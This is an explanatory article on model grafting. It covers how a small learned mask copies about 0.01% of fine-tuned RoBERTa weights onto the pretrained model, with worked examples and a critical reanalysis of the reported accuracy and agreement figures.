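# Model grafting: copying a tiny share of fine-tuned weights onto the pretrained model

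## Fine-tuning and the question of where a new skill is stored

Model grafting is a technique for finding which of a neural network's weights carry a newly learned ability. A researcher takes two copies of the network, one from before training on a task and one from after. The researcher then copies a small selection of weights from the trained copy into the earlier one and checks whether the patched network can do the task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They reported that in a language model with roughly a hundred million weights, copying a few thousand recovers most of the accuracy that training produced.

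### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models usually get their weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting words in a very large body of unlabelled text. For example, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pretrained RoBERTa, the model used in most of the early grafting experiments, on more than 160 gigabytes of English text. The training procedure hides a random sample of the words and word pieces in each passage, and the network predicts them. The weights at the end of this stage are called the pretrained weights, θ_pre.

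Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, θ_pre, and continues training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, to produce the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft. Both sets of weights have the same length and order, so one can subtract them position by position. The difference, θ_ft − θ_pre, is the weight change, which some papers call the task vector or the delta.

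Fine-tuning is short and changes the network's weights very little. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa's 109-million-weight predecessor, on eight language tasks, using between 234 and 36,816 update steps. The angular distance between the weights before and after was 0.001 to 0.027, on a scale where two unrelated random networks are 0.5 apart. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't hold any particular weight at its old value, and in practice most of them change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints of much larger models and found that fine-tuning on example answers left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a more careful test of equality on other checkpoints and found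 0.6–18.8% unchanged.

By contrast, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, can leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5–96% of weights did not change, and Zhu and colleagues found 36–92%. Some of this is due to rounding. These models store each weight in a 16-bit format, and a change smaller than the gap between two neighbouring representable numbers is lost. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that the updates exceeded the gap, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change. The total distance the weights move also depends on the kind of training. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that fine-tuning on example answers had moved several released models by about 15% of the overall size (the norm) of their weights, while a stage of preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better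 and worse answers, moved them by 0.1% or less.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of a model's weights, so knowing which ones changed is almost no help in finding where the new ability is stored.

### Skill localization and the definition of a graft

Panigrahi and colleagues called this problem "skill localization". By "skill" they mean the ability to do one particular fine-tuning task, as measured by accuracy or a similar score. Earlier work had looked for individual neurons whose activity correlates with a task. They objected that a neuron's activity depends on the input and on the many weights feeding into it, so it does not locate the skill in a compact part of the network. They instead asked which of the changed weights are enough, on their own, to give the pretrained network the new ability.

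Two quite different sets of weights could each be enough to produce the skill, and a set that is enough may also include weights that contribute nothing.

The definition needs one more object, the mask γ, which is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. (It has no connection with the hidden words in RoBERTa's pretraining, which the literature also calls masking.) A one means "take the fine-tuned value" and a zero means "keep the pretrained value". The grafted model is

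θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Take a network with just three weights. Suppose the pretrained values are (0.50, −1.20, 0.30), the fine-tuned values are (0.52, −1.10, 0.29), and the mask is (0, 1, 0). The weight change is (0.02, 0.10, −0.01), the mask keeps only its middle entry, and the grafted model is (0.50, −1.10, 0.30). A copied weight always arrives at its full fine-tuned value, never part of the way.

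The weights marked with a one form the region. A good region should be small, meaning that ‖γ‖₀, the number of ones, is tiny. The grafted model should also perform about as well as the fine-tuned one. If L measures error on the task, L should be low and about equal for both models. Either criterion is trivial to meet alone, since a mask of all ones reproduces the fine-tuned network exactly but locates nothing, and a mask of all zeros just gives back the pretrained network. For the same reason, the counts of unchanged weights after reinforcement learning are not enough to show where a skill is stored. If 80% of a network's stored weights stayed the same, copying the other 20% rebuilds the trained network without any search, but the regions sought in grafting are thousands of times smaller than that.

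The word "sparsity" has different meanings in different papers. Panigrahi and colleagues use it for the share of weights inside the region, so a sparsity of 0.01% means that one weight in ten thousand takes its fine-tuned value. Radiya-Dixit and Wang use it for the share of weights set to zero, and Mukherjee and colleagues use it for the share that training left unchanged. Calling the first quantity "region size" avoids the confusion.

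### The models, the tasks and the training

Most of the 2023 evidence comes from two pretrained networks that are tiny by 2026 standards. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers and roughly 125 million weights, and processes a whole passage at once. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is about the same size and predicts text one word piece at a time from left to right, as today's chat models do.

Panigrahi and colleagues calculated the percentages in their 2023 paper from a smaller total. For RoBERTa-base, a region size of 0.01% is fewer than 8,500 weights, which implies a total of about 85 million. The missing 40 million or so match the size of the embedding table, which has 768 numbers for each of some 50,000 word pieces. They froze that table during fine-tuning, so none of its weights could belong to a region.

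They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on thirteen tasks, seven that take a single text as input and six that take a pair. Six of the thirteen (SST-2, MNLI, RTE, QNLI, MRPC and QQP) come from GLUE, though the paper describes the majority as coming from there. GLUE is a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets.

| Task | Input | What the model must decide |
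|---|---|---|
| SST-2, MR | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative |
| CR | a sentence from a product review | positive or negative |
| MPQA | a short phrase from a news article | positive or negative opinion |
| Subj | a sentence | subjective or objective |
| TREC | a question | which of six kinds of answer it asks for |
| AG News | a news item | its topic |
| MNLI, SNLI | two statements | whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither |
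| RTE | two statements | whether the first implies the second |
| QNLI | a question and a sentence from Wikipedia | whether the sentence contains the answer |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | whether they mean the same |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | whether they mean the same |

In a one-sentence task, for example, a model should label "No reason to watch it." as negative. The two-sentence tasks tend to be harder, because the answer depends on how the two texts relate. Wang and colleagues give the pair "I have never seen a hummingbird" and "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The first sentence implies the second, since somebody who has never seen the bird has never seen it at rest, but the second does not imply the first.

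There are two common ways to get such a decision out of a language model. Standard fine-tuning adds a small new output layer with random starting weights and trains it along with the rest. Prompt-based fine-tuning rewrites the task as a gap to fill, which is what RoBERTa learned to do in pretraining. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, turn the review above into "No reason to watch it. It was ___." and compare the model's scores for two words in the gap, "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative:

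p(positive) = exp(s_great) / (exp(s_great) + exp(s_terrible))

where s is the model's raw score for a word. For a pair of statements, the gap goes between them and the candidate words are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". With 16 examples per class and the larger version of RoBERTa, this raised accuracy on SST-2 from 81.4% to 92.7%, and on SNLI from 48.4% to 77.2%. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two words, so that "terrible" stood for positive, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 83.2%. Evidently a good part of the method's success comes from what the network already knows about the words.

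Most of the grafting experiments use prompt-based fine-tuning. It suits grafting because it adds no new weights, so every weight in the fine-tuned network can be reset to its pretrained value. A new output layer would start from random weights and have no pretrained values to restore.

In a k-shot setting, the model trains on k labelled examples per class. Panigrahi and colleagues report 64-shot and 4096-shot results, with five random samples of the data for each. For a task with two labels, that means 128 and 8,192 examples. The smallest datasets don't have enough data for the 4096-shot setting. RTE, for example, has about 2,500 training pairs in all, so its 4096-shot results must rest on far fewer distinct examples. The researchers stopped the 4096-shot runs early to save time, by which point the models already got every training example right.

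The experiments use two optimisers. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the error would respond to a change in each weight, and moves each weight in proportion to that response. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running measure of how strongly the error has recently responded to that weight, so a weight with little influence on the error moves about as far as one with a lot. According to Shiromani, Adam, the method AdamW modifies, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate. Panigrahi and colleagues used SGD for their main results. With the embedding table frozen, SGD reached accuracy similar to AdamW's, but the choice of optimiser matters a good deal to whether a small region exists.

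### Similar methods, and another meaning of the word

Grafting differs from the search for lottery tickets, though the two are easy to confuse. The lottery ticket hypothesis, from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, holds that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained by itself. Researchers look for the subnetwork by setting all the other weights to zero and re-training what remains. A graft keeps the other weights at their pretrained values and involves no re-training. Panigrahi and colleagues confirmed that zeroing the other weights without re-training fails. In an intermediate approach, Radiya-Dixit and Wang learned a mask that sets some of BERT's pretrained weights to zero, where a graft would use fine-tuned values, and leaves the others unchanged. They found that removing anywhere from 1% to 40% of the weights in this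 way could teach the model a task with little loss of performance.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also ends with a small number of task-specific values, but researchers choose what can change before training rather than after it, and the rest of the pretrained network stays fixed. *Delta Tuning* (2022) divides these methods into those that train some of the existing weights, those that express the change in a more compact form, and those that add new weights. BitFit, in the first group, updates only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, which make up about 0.1% of the model. LoRA learns a correction to the pretrained weight matrices as the product of two thin matrices. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted between the network's layers.

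Grafting starts with a network in which nearly every weight was free to change during fine-tuning, and selects weights afterwards. It is a poor way to reduce training compute because it needs a full fine-tuning run first, although the result takes little space to store. It is useful as evidence about what ordinary fine-tuning did. A successful BitFit run shows that training only the biases can be sufficient, but not that ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill there, and in the 2023 experiments it did not. Panigrahi and colleagues combined the two approaches in one experiment by taking a region they had found by grafting, returning to the pretrained weights, and training only the weights in that region. The results of re-training the region need to be kept separate from those of the graft itself.

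More recently, "grafting" has also come to mean moving abilities between different language models. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks*, credit the 2023 paper as the first "Model Grafting", but their own system, GraftLLM, has this newer purpose. In one experiment, the source is Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and the target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two differ in size and design, so their weights do not correspond and cannot be copied directly. The source model generates training data, and the researchers fine-tune the whole target model on it. They then compress the resulting weight change by dropping small entries in some parts of the network, approximating others with thinner matrices, and storing the numbers with fewer bits. The compressed package, a "SkillPack", can be added to the target model or left off. Du and colleagues want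 a package that takes little storage and works well, and they do not investigate which individual weights are enough to provide the skill.

*BONSAI* (2026) extends the word "graft" even further, to the revision of a written document. A language model rewrites one set of instructions to include a technique from another, without transferring any weights.

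## How the mask is learned

Panigrahi and colleagues find the mask for a graft with a short run of gradient descent that updates only the mask and keeps the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fixed.

### The ideal mask

Suppose the region may contain at most s weights. The best mask then solves the problem

minimise L(θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)) over all γ in {0, 1}^d with ‖γ‖₀ ≤ s

Here d is the number of weights that could enter the region, and L is the grafted model's average loss on task examples. The loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate, is close to zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

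For RoBERTa-base, d is about 85.05 million. Each of the 12 layers has 2.36 million weights in its attention part, 4.72 million in its feed-forward part and about 3,000 in its two normalisation steps. The count excludes the embedding table and the output layer that produces the word scores, which uses a copy of the table's weights. Panigrahi and colleagues froze both. Training the output layer did not improve accuracy, and it made the regions larger. With the embeddings included, the 8,500 weights in a 0.01% region would be about 0.007% of the network.

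There are too many possible masks to try them all. The number of ways to choose 8,500 weights from 85 million has nearly 38,000 digits, and testing each mask means running the network on a set of examples. Gradient descent normally avoids such a search by making many small changes, but a mask entry that must be either 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) describes the same two obstacles in the related problem of training a network with few non-zero weights. A network with |θ| weights has 2^|θ| possible patterns of zeros, and the number of non-zero weights is not differentiable.

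One could instead give each weight a real-valued score and set its mask entry to one whenever the score is zero or more. Gradient descent can't train these scores directly because, as *Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations* (2018) points out, the gradient through such a threshold is zero almost everywhere. Moving a score from −3.0 to −2.9, for example, leaves the mask unchanged.

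### The relaxed mask

Panigrahi and colleagues let the mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search. They give each weight a real number S_i and apply the sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It is 0.0009 at S = −7, 0.5 at S = 0 and 0.9991 at S = 7. The mask is

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

where γ_base is the starting mask, a fixed list of zeros and ones. For a weight outside the starting mask, this reduces to γ_i = σ(S_i). For a weight inside it, γ_i = 1 − σ(S_i). In both cases σ(S_i) measures how far the search has flipped the entry from its starting value. The search begins with every σ(S_i) close to 0, so the first mask is almost identical to γ_base, and gradient descent then edits it by adding some weights and removing others. The paper does not give the exact starting value of S.

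During the search, a mask entry might be 0.3, which puts that weight 30% of the way from its pretrained value to its fine-tuned value. The network being optimised is therefore a blend of the two models, and it becomes a graft in the strict sense only if the entries end up at 0 or 1.

Other methods also avoid the zero gradient. *Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations* keeps the hard threshold when the network runs and uses the slope of a sigmoid only to calculate the gradient. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) sets each mask entry to 1 with probability σ(S) and to 0 otherwise. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns masks over the pretrained weights of models that handle images and text, and tries both a hard mask with an approximate gradient and a soft sigmoid mask. The soft mask's gradient is exact, but it is the gradient for a blended model, whereas with a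 hard mask the loss is always that of a model one could actually build.

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equation for the graft, adding a masked weight change to the base weights, but its mask switches whole rows and columns of the weight matrices on or off. This leaves far fewer mask entries to learn but makes the selected region coarser.

### The starting mask

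The starting mask marks the weights that changed most in fine-tuning, measured by |θ_ft − θ_pre|. For the 0.01% regions, Panigrahi and colleagues start from the top 10⁻⁵ of the weights, or about 850. For regions of other sizes, they start from a larger or smaller share.

The weights that changed most during fine-tuning are a reasonable first guess for the mask, because copying a weight that did not change does nothing. However, a weight can change a lot without affecting the task, and the weights that changed most make a poor region of this size on their own. Panigrahi and colleagues report that the starting mask agrees with the final region in many places. Still, if the final region has close to 8,500 weights, about nine tenths of them must have been added during the search.

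The choice of starting mask affects the result. In a single network trained on eight tasks at once, Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a separate region for each task, starting from an empty mask (γ_base = 0, so that γ = σ(S)). When they repeated the searches with the same top movers as the starting mask for every task, the regions overlapped more. Some of the overlap between two regions can therefore come from a shared starting mask rather than from anything the tasks have in common.

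### The gradient for one entry

Let g_i be the slope of the loss with respect to weight i at its current value, and let δ_i be the weight change, θ_ft,i − θ_pre,i. The current value of the weight is θ_pre,i + γ_i δ_i. A small change in S_i affects the loss through a chain of three effects:

- The mask entry γ_i changes at the rate σ′(S_i) if the weight is outside the starting mask, and −σ′(S_i) if it is inside.
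- The weight changes at the rate δ_i as γ_i changes.
- The loss changes at the rate g_i as the weight changes.

Multiplying these gives

∂L/∂S_i = g_i × δ_i × σ′(S_i) × (±1)

with the plus sign for weights outside the starting mask and the minus sign for weights inside it. The slope of the sigmoid is σ′(S) = σ(S)(1 − σ(S)), which is 0.25 at S = 0 and close to zero when S is far from 0 in either direction.

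The product g_i δ_i is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight moved from its pretrained value to its fine-tuned value. A negative product means that copying the weight should reduce the loss. When gradient descent updates S_i, the ±1 cancels in the resulting change to the mask, so a small step with learning rate η changes γ_i by about −η g_i δ_i σ′(S_i)². The mask entry therefore goes up for a helpful weight and down for a harmful one, whether or not the weight was in the starting mask.

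This is how the search can improve on the list of top movers, which takes account of the size of δ_i and ignores g_i.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has four weights and multiplies each by an input, then adds the results to get a score, z. The only training example has inputs x = (0.1, 2, 1, 0) and the label +1, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)). The pretrained weights are (0.5, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3), which give a score of 0.05 and a loss of 0.668. Fine-tuning adds (1.0, 0.6, 0.1, −0.8) to these weights. The resulting weights, (1.5, 0.7, −0.1, −0.5), give a score of 1.45 and a loss of 0.211.

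In this example, the starting mask contains only the weight that changed most in fine-tuning, so γ_base = (1, 0, 0, 0). The score is 0.15, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −1/(1 + e^0.15), or −0.463. Multiplying this slope by each input gives g_i, and multiplying g_i by the corresponding weight change gives the last column of the table.

| Weight | Input | Weight change | Loss when grafting this weight alone | g_i δ_i at the start of the search |
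|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.621 | −0.046 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.252 | −0.555 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.621 | −0.046 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.668 | 0 |

Weight 1 changed the most, but its input is so small that grafting it barely reduces the loss. Weight 2 changed only 60% as much, yet grafting it alone achieves 91% of fine-tuning's improvement. Weight 4 changed the second most but has no effect on this example.

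Weight 2 is outside the starting mask, so the gradient for S₂ is −0.555 σ′(S₂). Gradient descent raises S₂, and γ₂ rises with it. S₃ also rises, but only a twelfth as fast. Weight 1 is inside the starting mask, so its gradient has the opposite sign, +0.046 σ′(S₁). S₁ therefore falls, and γ₁ = 1 − σ(S₁) moves even closer to 1. S₄ doesn't change. If the label were −1 instead of +1, S₁, S₂ and S₃ would each move in the opposite direction, and the search would begin to remove weight 1 from the region.

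If every S_i starts at −7 and the learning rate is 20, γ₂ passes 0.5 after roughly 100 steps and is close to 1 within a few more, while γ₃ is still about 0.001. If the search stops here, the region consists of weights 1 and 2, and the loss is 0.231. Adding weight 2 lowers the loss by 0.390, less than the straight-line estimate of 0.555, because the loss curve flattens as the score rises. The same flattening reduces the push on weight 3 by more than half once weight 2 is in the region. Weight 3 would still join, but only after about 2,500 more steps.

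In this example, the search doesn't find the best single-weight region, which is weight 2 alone. It also keeps weight 1, which was in the starting mask and helps very slightly, because it removes a weight only when copying that weight makes the loss worse. It would have kept weight 4 too if that weight had been in the starting mask, even though weight 4 contributes nothing. Some of the 850 weights in a real starting mask could therefore remain without being useful.

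### The learning rate and the number of steps

In the main experiments, Panigrahi and colleagues ran the mask search for 100 steps of SGD with 1,024 examples per step and a learning rate of 10⁷. They had fine-tuned the network with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01, so the rate for the mask was at least a billion times larger.

A learning rate as high as 10⁷ makes sense because the gradient is the product of three quantities that all start small. In a network with 85 million weights, one weight usually has little influence on the loss, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at the starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss has a slope of −0.001 with respect to a helpful weight, that fine-tuning changed the weight by 0.001, and that S starts at −7, where σ′ is about 0.0009. The gradient is then about −10⁻⁹. With a learning rate of 0.01,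 the first step would move S by about 10⁻¹¹, and 100 steps would barely change it. With a learning rate of 10⁷, the first step moves S by 0.009. The steps then grow as S approaches the steep part of the sigmoid, and the mask entry passes 0.5 after a little over 110 steps.

Because of this acceleration, the search behaves rather like a cutoff on g_i δ_i. If the product stays constant, a helpful weight from outside the starting mask needs about

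e^(−S_start) / (η |g_i δ_i|)

steps to bring its mask entry to 0.5. Starting from −7 with the published settings, entries with a product larger than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ get there within 100 steps. An entry with half that product reaches only about 0.002. In a real search the products do change from step to step, and they tend to shrink as the loss falls, which delays the weights still waiting to enter. But the general point holds: with a fixed learning rate, running for longer lets weaker weights into the region.

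The ideal problem includes the limit s on the mask's size, but the relaxed problem drops it and doesn't penalise a large mask. Panigrahi and colleagues keep the region small by starting close to a small mask and stopping early. They mention that one could add a penalty on the sum of the σ(S_i), but found that taking few steps was enough. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) later added such a penalty in *Localize-and-Stitch* to control the region's size more finely.

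Stopping early controls the region's size only crudely, because the number of steps also affects how well the search chooses the region. When Panigrahi and colleagues moved to datasets with up to 50,000 training examples per class, they trained the mask for ten times as many epochs (passes through the data) and reported regions of 0.03% to 0.12% of the weights.

Finding the mask takes few steps but about as much computation as fine-tuning. The search learns one value of S for each of the 85 million weights, and each step needs a gradient for the whole network. For a task with two labels in the 4096-shot setting, 100 steps of 1,024 examples amount to 102,400 example passes, or 12.5 passes through the training set. Fine-tuning took 16,384 steps of 2, 4 or 8 examples, or between about 33,000 and 131,000 example passes.

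### What the paper leaves unstated

Panigrahi and colleagues do not say outright in their 2023 paper which examples they used to fit the mask, but they almost certainly used the training examples. In the 64-shot setting, each step of the search used the full batch, which is consistent with a training set of 128 examples for a two-label task. In the experiments with larger datasets, they attribute the longer mask training to the larger number of training examples, and they used the separate validation set to choose training settings. If the mask search used only training examples, the grafted model's accuracy on test data is a fair measurement.

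The search normally uses the correct labels, and choosing a mask can itself be a form of training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* showed this with networks whose weights were random and never trained. The networks learned only which weights to set to zero, yet they reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A mask search for a graft has much less freedom, since it runs for only 100 steps and alters about one weight in ten thousand, but it could still pick a combination of fine-tuned values that solves the task somewhat differently from the full fine-tuned model. Fitting the mask to the trained model's own answers instead of the correct labels can reduce this risk. Panigrahi and colleagues did this in a side experiment that tracked regions during fine-tuning.

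The paper also does not explain how the soft mask becomes a list of zeros and ones. Some cutoff must exist, because without one it would be impossible to count fewer than 8,500 weights in a region or re-train only those weights. He et al. round σ(S) to 0 or 1 in their version, and the same step would be the natural choice here.

Rounding should make little difference for entries close to 0. If every entry outside the region ended at 0.001, the entries would add up to about 85,000, ten times the size of the region, but together they would move the network only a thousandth of the way towards the fine-tuned model. Rounding matters more for entries that finish in the middle. Rounding an entry from 0.6 to 1 moves that weight by 40% of the change fine-tuning made to it. If many entries finish there, the final graft could perform noticeably better or worse than the blended model that the search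 optimised.

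## Accuracy recovered on thirteen language tasks

For each of the thirteen tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with SGD, searched for a region of at most 0.01% of the weights, and compared the grafted model with the fine-tuned one on test data. The scores are averages over five fine-tuned models in the 64-shot setting and three in the 4096-shot setting.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Grafted, 64-shot | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Grafted, 4096-shot | Agreement, 4096-shot |
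|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| CR | 90.2 | 89.5 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| MR | 85.0 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| MPQA | 85.4 | 84.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| AG News | 88.2 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 95.1 |
| Subj | 91.2 | 91.7 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| TREC | 93.1 | 86.8 | – | – | – |
| **Average of one-text tasks, without TREC** | 88.4 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 95.2 |
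| QNLI | 77.8 | 76.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| SNLI | 76.5 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| MNLI | 67.5 | 64.6 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 86.4 |
| RTE | 66.9 | 66.2 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 88.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | 82.5 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| QQP (F1) | 68.7 | 66.9 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 93.3 |
| **Average of two-text tasks** | 73.3 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 88.9 |

All figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of test inputs that the two models label the same way. For MRPC and QQP, the table gives F1 scores instead of accuracies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs labeled equivalent that are equivalent) and recall (the share of equivalent pairs that the model labels equivalent).

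Grafting lowers accuracy very little on the tasks with a single text. In the 4096-shot setting, the average falls by 0.7 points, with no loss on SST-2 and CR. On the tasks with two texts, the average falls by 3.4 points, and all six scores are lower. The same table also compares how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the grafted models do better throughout.

Some of the individual differences are too small to mean much. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested SST-2 models on 872 sentences and RTE models on 277 pairs, as did Gao and colleagues. Panigrahi and colleagues probably used the same test sets, since they took their prompts from Gao and colleagues and their training schedule from Malladi and colleagues. If so, the grafted model's lead of 0.1 points on SST-2 is about one sentence, and its loss of 2.3 points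 on RTE is about six pairs. The 64-shot RTE scores also vary by several points between training samples, far more than the difference of 0.7 points. On MNLI, however, the 4096-shot loss is 3.8 points, and scores vary by less than half a point between runs.

CR, MRPC and TREC, like RTE, have too little data for a true 4096-shot run. Gao and colleagues count 1,775 training examples in CR, 3,668 in MRPC, and 5,452 in TREC, the only task with no 4096-shot result.

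A model can get a high F1 score on MRPC without any skill. Wang and colleagues reported that 68% of its sentence pairs are equivalent, so a model that always answers "equivalent" has 68% precision and perfect recall, which gives an F1 of about 81. The 64-shot fine-tuned model barely beats this score, and the grafted model falls below it. The 4096-shot models are more informative. The fine-tuned model scores 9 points above the constant answer, and the grafted model keeps about 5 of those points.

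### Checking the 95% claim

Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafting recovers at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every dataset. On QNLI in the 4096-shot setting, for example, dividing the grafted score by the fine-tuned score gives 84.7 / 88.0, or 96%.

The claim holds for all twelve tasks with a 4096-shot result. The one-text tasks range from 98% on AG News to just over 100% on SST-2, and the two-text tasks from 95.4% on MNLI to 97% on RTE. On MNLI, SNLI, MRPC and QQP, the grafted score passes the 95% threshold by a point or less.

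In the 64-shot setting, three of the thirteen tasks miss it:

- TREC: 86.8 / 93.1 = 93.2%
- MRPC: 76.9 / 82.5 = 93.2%
- SNLI: 72.1 / 76.5 = 94.2%

The grafted model falls short by 1.5 points on MRPC and 0.6 points on SNLI, both smaller than the variation between training samples. Its clearest failure is on TREC, where it loses 6.3 points, or about 30 of the 500 test questions, and its score varies by less than a point between samples.

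Panigrahi and colleagues say they report 4096-shot results unless they note otherwise, so the claim is accurate for the setting they most likely had in mind, but not for every score in their table.

### The share of the gain

*Specialist Mediators* (2026), a paper on locating the effects of fine-tuning, describes grafting as a way to find which weight changes "recover a task". Measuring recovery as a share of the final accuracy overstates the graft's contribution on some tasks, because the pretrained model can already do part of them. With the prompt "It was ___.", for example, RoBERTa can often tell a good review from a bad one before seeing any labelled examples.

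The main results omit the pretrained model's own score, but a control experiment gives a close substitute. Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted randomly chosen regions containing 0.01% of the weights, and the resulting models scored 77.8% on SST-2, 65.8% on AG News, 50.7% on QNLI and 51.6 (F1) on QQP. Making the random regions ten times larger changed no score by more than 0.2 points. Random grafts of this size evidently do almost nothing, so their scores should be very close to the pretrained model's.

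The 95% measure is weak because it counts accuracy the pretrained model already had. On SST-2, the pretrained model scores 77.8 and the fine-tuned model 92.3, so a graft that transferred nothing would still count as recovering 84% of the performance. On AG News, it would count as recovering 71%.

A stricter measure counts only the improvement that fine-tuning produced:

share of gain = (A_graft − A_pre) / (A_ft − A_pre)

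where A_pre, A_ft and A_graft are the scores of the pretrained, fine-tuned and grafted models. Panigrahi and colleagues use the same formula later in their paper, for a network trained on several tasks at once, but not for the thirteen separate tasks. With the random-graft score in place of A_pre, the calculation for QNLI is (84.7 − 50.7) / (88.0 − 50.7), or 34.0 / 37.3, which is 91%.

| Task | Score before fine-tuning (estimate) | Share of final score, 4096-shot | Share of gain, 4096-shot | Share of gain, 64-shot |
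|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 100% | 101% | 94% |
| AG News | 65.8 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| QQP (F1) | 51.6 | 96% | 88% | 89% |

On this measure, only SST-2 stays above 95% in the 4096-shot setting. The correction matters even when the raw loss is small. In the 64-shot setting, the grafted model scores 0.8 points below the fine-tuned model on SST-2, but fine-tuning had raised the score by less than 13 points, so the graft loses 6% of the gain.

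There are no random-graft scores for the other tasks, but for some of them guessing gives a rough upper limit on the share of the fine-tuning gain that the graft recovers. MNLI and SNLI have three labels, so guessing gets about a third right. If the pretrained model does at least that well, the graft recovers at most about 92% of the gain on MNLI and 93% on SNLI. If the pretrained model does better than guessing, these figures are lower, because the accuracy the graft loses relative to full fine-tuning is a larger part of a smaller gain.

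Even so, recovering about nine tenths of the gain from one weight in ten thousand is striking, and the evidence is strongest on QNLI. The pretrained model scores at chance on that task, so the graft has to supply nearly all of the ability. SST-2 has the better headline figure but is weaker evidence, because the pretrained model already had much of the ability.

The accuracy loss looks even larger when measured in mistakes. On QNLI, the grafted model has an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 12.0% for the fine-tuned model, so it makes about 28% more mistakes.

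A larger region recovers only some of the remaining accuracy. With 0.05% of the weights, accuracy on QNLI rises from 84.7% to 86.0%. With 1%, or about 850,000 weights, it reaches 86.5%, still 1.5 points short of full fine-tuning. So a few thousand weights provide most of the gain, and the next several hundred thousand add little. The rest of the gain may be spread thinly over the network, or the search may be failing to find the right weights. The AG News results support the second explanation, at least in part. Accuracy on that task drops from 91.1% to 89.9% when the region grows from 0.01% to 0.05%, even though a larger region could contain all of the smaller one and add only weights that help.

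*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) reports the gain over the starting model directly. The researchers copied a whole block of weights from reasoning-trained models into six matching instruction-tuned models. The grafted models scored an average of 4.2 percentage points higher than the ungrafted ones on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.6. A gain of that size would be hard to judge from the grafted models' accuracy alone.

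### Do the two models give the same answers?

Two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, which is how often the grafted and fine-tuned models give the same label, correct or not. They treat high agreement as evidence that the graft has captured the fine-tuned model's skill.

The paper's text reports agreement of 93% for one-sentence tasks and 86% for two-sentence tasks, but the figures in its results table average 95.2% and 88.9%. The text's figures can't be averages of the table's entries, because they match the lowest entry in each group after rounding (93.3% for MPQA and 86.4% for MNLI). They may therefore be unlabelled minimums.

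On QNLI, the models agree on 88.9% of the inputs, so about one input in nine gets a different label after grafting. QNLI has only two labels, which means that whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of inputs that only the fine-tuned model gets right, and b the share that only the grafted model gets right. Then

a + b = 100 − 88.9 = 11.1

a − b = 88.0 − 84.7 = 3.3

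which gives a = 7.2 and b = 3.9. In a test of 1,000 questions, the graft would spoil about 72 correct answers and fix about 39 wrong ones. The net loss of 33 hides more than three times as many changed answers.

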